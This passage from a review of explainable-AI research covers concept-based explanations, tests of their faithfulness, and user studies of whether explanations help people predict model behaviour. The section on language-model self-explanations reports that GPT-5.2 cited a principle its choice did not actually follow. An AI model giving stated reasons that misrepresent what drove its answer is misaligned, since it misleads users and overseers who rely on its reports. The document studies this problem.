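A next step is to look at the cases in which the named concepts fail. *AnyBottle* (2026) automates this by building a bottleneck one concept at a time from a large pool of features that an algorithm has found in a network. Each round looks only at cases in which the bottleneck disagrees with a black-box model and adds the concept that best accounts for those disagreements. On six image and two text datasets, the bottlenecks needed fewer concepts than those built by similar methods and stayed close to the black box. The manager could do the same manually by collecting the situations in which her concepts predict the wrong route and looking for what they share.

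Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, were among the first to find concepts without human labels. Their method, ACE, works in four steps:

1. It cuts 50 pictures of a class into segments at three sizes, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. It runs each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations.
3. It discards segments that fit their group badly.
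4. It calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group.

The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. A user who had tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed this.

People found most of the concepts coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six segments 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less on names. When they described a concept in one word, 56 percent on average used the most common word or a synonym.

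Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affected the network's predictions. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly. They then pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still identified the class more than 80 percent of the time, so its predictions for those classes hardly depended on how the parts were arranged. However, pictures with holes or scattered pieces are unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the errors after removal.

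In March 2026, the MIT News article *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* described a method that turns a network's own features into a bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder extracts the features, and a language model that can process images names them. The language model then marks which images contain each concept. According to the paper, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), it labels up to 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25. The researchers train a concept layer on these labels, keep the original network's earlier layers frozen, and put a simple classifier on top. Each prediction may use only five concepts.

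In tests that included bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other leading bottlenecks, though less accurate than black boxes. MIT News also reports that leakage remains a problem. The explanation may also not match the features, because the concept layer learns from the language model's labels. If the language model misnames a feature, the layer learns what that name means instead of what the feature originally responded to. As with CW-Net, the explanations describe the rebuilt model.

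Filtering the discovered concepts can introduce the designers' expectations. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to score each concept and drops those with low scores, including concepts that seem to be shortcuts, such as the background. This makes sense when building a new classifier that should not use shortcuts. In an explanation of an existing classifier, it would remove the basketball jerseys. Bjøru and colleagues warn against this because a list of the concepts a model should use may hide unwanted concepts that it does use.

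### Concepts without words

All these methods end with a person or a language model naming something in the network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the words people already have are not enough. The robot's network might contain a feature that responds to faint edges near the floor, but only while the robot is turning. "Step" would fit some of these cases and "glare" others, so whichever name the manager chose, she would mispredict the rest. A bigger vocabulary test would not help, because the feature matches none of the concepts she could supply.

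People may still be able to learn such a concept from examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Their analysis suggested that some of its knowledge went beyond what human players know. To test whether people could learn it, they gave four top grandmasters positions typical of these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

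Here the users learn the model's concepts instead of supplying their own, which reverses the usual direction of concept-based explanation. Testing whether they can now recognise the cases and choose well in them is also more useful than asking whether a concept has the right name. But these users were four of the world's best chess players, who already understood the game deeply. An office manager with no training in robotics might need far more examples, or might never see what they have in common.

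### Auditing the concept detectors

If software detects the concepts, someone has to check that it responds to the right evidence. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) does this by covering parts of an image and recording how each concept's score changes. The paper audits two systems that detect lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in pictures of the retina. One is based on MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other is a general model that answers questions about images.

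They measure faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they cover and how much its score changes. If covering more of the blood vessels does not change the "blood vessels" score more, the score is responding to something else. They measure stability by adding a date or logo to the image and comparing the regions that matter before and after:

stability = regions in both sets / regions in either set

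If each set has ten regions and they share eight, the stability is 8/12, or 0.67.

The results varied by concept and by system. MedSAM was better at locating the evidence, but the general model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable with some of the added marks. An overall score for either system would therefore mislead a doctor who cares about a particular sign.

The audit also fits a simple stand-in model to the changes in each score. For MedSAM, this stand-in accounted for 85 percent of the variation, so the score's responses were predictable, but they could still depend on the wrong part of the image. Neither system made a diagnosis, so the audit covers only the step from image to concept. A doctor would still need to edit or remove a concept to learn whether a diagnostic model uses it.

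### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain their own answers, and users can ask follow-up questions in their own words. These explanations are hard to check against the model by removing features, because one sentence may refer to many internal features. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead test whether the explanations help predict the model's behavior.

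In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers then find a real patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Other language models predict the first model's answer for this patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Since there is less room for improvement when the predictions are already good, the gain is

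gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent of the original errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from early 2026 or earlier on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations made its answers easier to predict, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The gains were largest for diabetes (43 percent) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6 percent). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predicted. For Qwen3-32B, this limited the possible gain to 78 percent, and the actual gain was 36 percent.

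An explanation can help with prediction without reflecting any insight into the model's own workings. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for instance from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family. The drop is evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But a model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the explanations contributed was a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

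Between about 6 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle, though clear and respectable, had not determined its choice.

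Matton and colleagues (2025) used a more targeted test, changing one concept in a question at a time. Mayne and colleagues report that Matton's team also found explanations less faithful on ethical questions, and found them less faithful in larger models, whereas they themselves found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. Mayne and colleagues object that changing a single concept misses combinations, and that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer data. But a user who wants to know whether a patient's sex influenced an answer needs an edit that changes only the sex. She can use predictions over many realistic cases to judge how far to rely on the explanations in general.

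### Catching an explanation that echoes its user

When a user supplies the concepts, the examples or the weight on familiar reasons, the explanation can restate her own opinion in technical terms instead of describing the model. Tests on the model she cares about may not reveal this, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can instead use cases where they do know it.

One way to check an explanation method is to test it with a meaningless concept. TCAV's significance test does a version of this by comparing scores with those expected by chance. Goyal and colleagues tested their generator by attaching a random yes-or-no label to pictures of coloured digits, and the label's estimated effect was close to zero, at 0.003. A method that always returned zero would also pass this test, so they also tested a concept that had to matter, the digit itself. Its average effect was 0.152,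 compared with an expected maximum of about 0.2. In the manager's case, an analyst could give a random set of corridor pictures an invented name and see whether the software produces an explanation with it.

Another control is to test the explanation method on a model that does not use the concept. In one of the experiments with bars, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green. The network nevertheless learned to classify them by orientation alone, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers changed a bar's colour. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible, which would have wrongly confirmed a user's suspicion that the network relied on colour. Changing the colours was necessary because a model trained to ignore a concept may still use it, as networks trained on more lopsided data did with colour.

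When researchers plant a rule in the data, they know what the model should be using. Yeh and colleagues made pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, but only five kinds determined the correct labels. They had several algorithms find five concepts each, then showed people typical examples of those concepts. Participants identified all five relevant shapes from the concepts found by the researchers' own method, compared with an average of three for ACE and just under four for two standard statistical methods. Each method had only eight participants, and the algorithms were given the number of concepts to find, which is rarely known in practice. A trained network may also solve a task without following the planted rule exactly, so it is worth editing the pictures to check whether the network follows the rule.

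The same idea can test a system that adapts to its user. Engineers could build two robots, one that avoids people and one that avoids glare, and confirm each behaviour by editing the camera images. They would then give both robots to a manager who suspects that people are the cause and a colleague who suspects glare, without telling them which robot is which. Each robot's explanation should name the same cause for both users, even if the wording differs. If the explanations change with the user but not with the robot, they reflect what each user already suspects. The software that penalises unfamiliar reasons could fail this test if the penalty is high.

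## Checking that people understand the model better

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness without helping its reader understand the model. The office manager may get a correct account of the robot's detours, find it clear, and still expect the wrong route. Researchers therefore test people as well as explanations, but their measures show quite different things.

| Measure | What participants do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
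|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Pick the explanation they find more helpful | People like it | Whether they learned anything |
| Self-rated understanding | Rate how well they understand the model | They feel that they understand | Whether they do |
| Agreement with a stated belief | Say how far they agree with a claim about the model | They hold or reject that belief | What they expect the model to do next |
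| Concept matching | Match a concept to its picture | The concept is recognisable | Whether the model uses it |
| Task performance | Do a job with the model's help | The explanation improves their decisions | Whether they learned about the model or only about the case |
| Prediction test | Predict the model's output on new cases | Their mental model works for such cases | Whether they know the real cause |

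### What people like and what they recognise

*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck for video. Its concepts are recurring movements, which software finds by grouping the paths that points follow from frame to frame. In one study, 50 people saw a video, a question about it, the model's answer and two explanations. They chose the explanation that "better helps you understand why the model chose its answer". They preferred TraCE's explanation to one that described motion in words 70.4 percent of the time, and to one based on body poses 85.6 percent of the time.

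The researchers say that these figures measure "perceived helpfulness". Participants did not have to predict anything, so the study could not show whether they had misunderstood the models. It also included only examples in which both models gave the same correct answer. This stopped accuracy from influencing the preferences, but participants never had to work out why a model was wrong.

A separate TraCE study tested whether people recognise the concepts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept matched the movement in the four clips that activated it most strongly. TraCE's concepts averaged 4.22, compared with 2.67 when the researchers substituted a random concept without telling participants. For pose concepts, the averages were 2.52 with the right concept and 2.55 with a random one, so the ratings gave no evidence that people could tell which concept belonged to the clips. The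 preference study did not include random concepts as a control.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used a matching task with right and wrong answers. Fifty-eight people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72.1 percent of the time with ConEx, which finds its concepts automatically, compared with 58.5 percent for ACE and 34.3 percent for a third method. Guessing would give 20 percent. Users have to recognise a concept before they can reason with it, but the task did not test whether people could predict what the network would do with the picture.

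Users can also rate a tool highly while still having basic questions. The ten non-experts who tried *ConceptExplainer* generally found it easy to understand. However, Huang and colleagues report that one of them asked why the network had misclassified pictures whose concepts strongly favoured the right class, and the tool could not explain this.

### Predicting what a network will say

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Forward simulation is flawed because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, if the explanation were just the word "zebra", everyone could predict "zebra" without learning how the network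 works.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) closed this loophole by hiding the explanations during the test. Each of the 1,150 participants went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Some participants saw no explanations while studying, and others saw one of six kinds of saliency map. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually, which the researchers made without using the network. Each group had about 30 people.

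The experiment covered three situations. One network told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the network's predictions were wrong, so someone who simply named the right animal would predict the network correctly only half the time. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds for some of the groups:

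| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Simple gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad map | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM map | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky result is the clearest success. People would expect a network to use the animal, and Grad-CAM helped them discover that it used the snow or grass. But the best method depended on the task, and no map significantly improved predictions for the foxes. Colin and colleagues infer from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves that group did slightly better than the group without explanations.

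They also compared the results with a standard faithfulness score, which measures how far the network's output drops as the software deletes the highlighted pixels. The score did not predict which maps helped people, and some of the maps with the best scores were among the least useful. They suspect that the maps failed for the foxes because the highlighted regions looked alike in both species, so knowing which regions affected the output did not show people what the network was responding to in them.

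Concepts are supposed to supply this missing information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports tests of CRAFT on the same three datasets, along with a version of CRAFT that gave people the concepts without maps of where they appeared. CRAFT helped significantly on only two of the three datasets.

Other prediction tests have been more discouraging. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a study in which neither concept explanations nor counterfactuals helped people more than example pictures of each class. It also cites Hase and Bansal, who tested several explanation methods and found that only LIME improved people's predictions, and only for data in tables. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text and see how the model's prediction and explanation changed. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance,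 with or without explanations, even when the model was a simple weighted count of words.

### Better decisions without better predictions

One experiment shows why task performance is a poor substitute for a prediction test. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model. One group saw no explanations and another saw how much each feature had contributed to the estimate. A third saw a single altered house that the model would value €50,000 lower, and the fourth saw a range of such alterations. Everyone then completed three blocks of tasks:

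1. In 20 trials, they saw a house, the model's estimate and their group's explanation, then guessed the true price.
2. In 20 more, they saw only the house and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. Afterwards they saw the correct answers and the explanation.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate.

In the first block, people who saw ranges guessed the price slightly better than people who saw no explanation, by about 0.16 on a standardised scale. In the third block, they chose the model significantly more often, but not when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect.

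In the second block, no group guessed the model's estimate significantly better than another. This was the only direct test of whether people understood the model, and the feedback after each trial gave them many chances to learn.

Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the first block that ranges improve "model understanding". A simpler possibility is that ranges persuaded people to stay closer to the model's estimate, which was on the screen. That alone could improve their guesses, because people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the model. The claim that ranges are better than the other explanations is also too strong, because the three kinds did not differ significantly.

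### When real people correct the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated the experts who corrected their concept bottlenecks. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested corrections with real people in two studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025).

In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin lesions. A bottleneck with 22 clinical concepts gave a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten. Participants could move a slider for each concept and see whether the diagnosis changed. They did so for 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Their accuracy was about the same with corrections (78.6 percent) as without them (78.0 percent).

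When the experts made no corrections, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8 percent of the time, more often than its accuracy justified. When they did make corrections, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections helped people judge how far to trust the model. However, the experts chose when to make corrections, and they may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

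In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a less accurate one. The concepts were facts about the game, such as the total value of the player's cards. The researchers scored each move against a standard strategy guide.

| Shown to players | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
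| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts improved players' moves, though the evidence is weak. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.084. Letting players correct the concepts did not significantly improve their moves any further.

Players agreed with the model in 86.7 percent of the moves where they made corrections, compared with 77.1 percent of the others. The researchers interpret this as trust, but a correction can also change the model's advice to match what the player already wanted to do. Players had agreed with the model's original advice in only 76.7 percent of the moves they corrected, almost the same share as in the others. The higher agreement after corrections may therefore reflect changes in the advice rather than greater trust.

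In both studies, people's changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but only the less accurate blackjack model made better decisions as a result. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weigh concepts differently from people, and leakage could have the same effect. In the blackjack study, the researchers classed only 83 of the 243 changes as attempts to correct an error. With the rest, players seemed to be testing how the model would respond. Such testing is a sensible way to learn about a model, but the study did not ask players to predict the model's advice, so it can't show what they learned.

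At the end, players rated the quality of the explanations on a standard questionnaire. Those who had used the accurate model without any explanations gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, close to the highest group average of 0.78. The questionnaire was therefore not measuring what people got from the explanations.

### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand complex systems better than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports on an experiment that found this illusion with AI explanations. When researchers asked participants to apply their understanding, they consistently lowered their ratings of how well they understood the system.

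Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both confidence and accuracy. Twenty-eight people saw how GPT-4, an older language model, had answered a yes-or-no question, and predicted its answer to a related one. They predicted first without the model's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

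The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. But a plausible detail could also lead people away from a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, the model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

The order of the two phases makes the results harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues criticise designs in which everyone works without explanations first, because practice alone may make participants better at the task or more confident. A control group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much of the rise in confidence came from the explanations.

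Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, could make overconfidence worse. Suppose the manager thinks the robot avoids people, but it actually avoids glare. If every situation she sees has either both people and glare or neither, she will predict every route correctly. Each correct prediction will make her surer of her theory, and an explanation phrased in terms of people will seem to confirm it.

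The experiments described here offer only indirect evidence of this bias, because none recorded participants' beliefs about the model and tracked whether the explanations entrenched them. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a related problem, in which explanations based on rules or examples led people to rely more on AI predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

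Some remedies have partly worked. Asking people to use their understanding makes them less overconfident, though it doesn't by itself teach them anything about the model. In the house-price study by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence for every answer were better at telling when the model was right. In one of the studies by Lai and colleagues, greying out irrelevant words led people to accept fewer of a classifier's mistakes. The husky experiment is the best evidence that an explanation can correct a false expectation. Its participants saw many cases in which the obvious theory failed, along with maps that pointed to a better one.

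### Language models in place of participants

Prediction tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the language models can predict well while making little use of the explanations.

In one study, language models stood in for people and predicted the output of text classifiers on test cases that the classifier got wrong half the time. A model that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50 percent. Yet on several datasets, a model that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70 percent. It must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts misled both.

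Adding explanations changed the predictions little, and the quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. In a test with short biographies, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". The stand-in averaged 71.2 percent with both methods.

Replacing the class names with labels like "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then help by revealing which class each label stands for. The researchers added a sham explanation that did only that. It beat every real concept method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a sham as a baseline and using many cases where the classifier is wrong.

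Hong and Roth also compared people with language models. Explanations improved the language models' accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of explanation, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, while random guesses would match half the time. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37 percent from models' explanations of themselves, but they also used language models to make the predictions, so people might gain much less.

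### Who supplied the concepts

If letting users put their own reasoning into an explanation improves their understanding, the evidence should come from people who did so and then predicted the model better. The main user studies don't provide it:

| Study | Who or what supplied the terms of the explanation | Did people predict the model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Saliency methods, without named concepts | Yes |
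| Röber and colleagues | The designers, who chose the features of a house | Yes |
| Hong and Roth | The language model | Yes |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Labelled image collections | Yes |
| Furby and colleagues | Dermatologists and the researchers | No |
| Lee, Hong and colleagues | An algorithm | No |
| Elisha and colleagues | A language model and an algorithm | No |
| Huang and colleagues | An algorithm | No |

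A non-exhaustive literature search found two user studies in which people supplied the concepts themselves, both of which Furby and colleagues cite. In one, by Barker and colleagues, the concepts people identified varied widely, and a model that used them performed worse than one that used concepts it had identified itself. In the other, Mysore and colleagues built a system that recommends documents using a mixture of user-provided and automatic concepts. Its recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate when users edited the concepts. Neither study tested whether people could predict the model's outputs.

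Two studies described earlier came close to testing whether people understand a model better when it is explained in their own terms. Students named the concepts for the *Sokoban* puzzles, but these students did not take part in the learning study. In the first study by Lai and colleagues, participants marked the words they considered relevant, but then judged film reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. In the studies of goal priorities, people identified or applied priorities that the researchers had set.

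### Designing the missing study

An experiment could fill this gap using simulated versions of the two robots described earlier, one avoiding people and the other avoiding glare. Participants would first watch a robot in situations where people and glare always occur together, so that either theory fits. They would write down what they think the robot responds to, how sure they are, and five concepts they would like to ask about. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

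- The *self-chosen* group learns how much adding or removing each of their own concepts changes the robot's choice.
- The *fixed* group gets the same information about concepts that another participant chose. Both groups then see equally good concepts on average, so a difference between them is due to the concepts being their own.
- The *shuffled* group sees explanations in their own concepts, but the software reassigns the effects to the concepts at random in each situation. This shows how much of any benefit comes from the extra attention, or from seeing one's own words.
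- The *no-explanation* group sees only the situations and the robot's routes.

After studying these examples, all participants would predict the robot's route in 20 new situations without seeing any explanations. In ten of them, people and glare would again be both present or both absent. The other ten would contain only one of the two. A participant who still believes in the wrong cause would get the first ten right and the second ten wrong, so the study can distinguish people who learned something from those whose old theory happened to fit the first ten.

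Each participant would also see a randomly chosen robot, so some would start with the right theory and others with the wrong one. The main result would be the accuracy of those who started with the wrong theory. The accuracy of the others would show whether explanations also lead people to abandon correct beliefs. Participants would rate their confidence before and after, to test whether people who explain the robot in their own terms become more confident without becoming more accurate.

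The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Colin and colleagues' fox test and the study by Hong and Roth both suggest that people predict about 60 percent of outputs correctly without explanations. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance threshold and one prediction per person. Each group then needs

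n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Four groups would need about 1,400 people. If only half of the participants start with the wrong theory, the researchers would have to recruit twice as many.

Asking each person for several predictions reduces these numbers, but not in proportion, because someone who gets one prediction right is more likely to get the next one right too. With m predictions per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of people is

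n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

If each person makes 20 predictions, each group needs about 52 people instead of 353 when the correlation between one person's predictions is 0.1, and about 119 when it is 0.3. Assuming a correlation of 0.1, the same calculation shows that Colin and colleagues' groups of 30, with 21 predictions per person, could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 13 percentage points over a baseline of 60 percent. Their fox result therefore doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

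Comparing self-chosen with fixed concepts will probably need the most people, since both groups receive accurate explanations. Detecting a difference between 70 and 75 percent accuracy takes about 1,250 people per group if each person makes one prediction, or about 180 if each makes 20 and the correlation between one person's predictions is 0.1. A study with 50 people per group could show that concept explanations work, but would probably miss a benefit of this size from letting users choose the concepts.

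The same design would work for goal priorities. Participants would say how many minutes of delay they consider as bad as a collision. They would then see the robot's choices explained using either the robot's figure or their own. An explanation using the participant's figure would be wrong about any robot with a different one, so the most informative test cases are junctions where the two figures lead to different routes.
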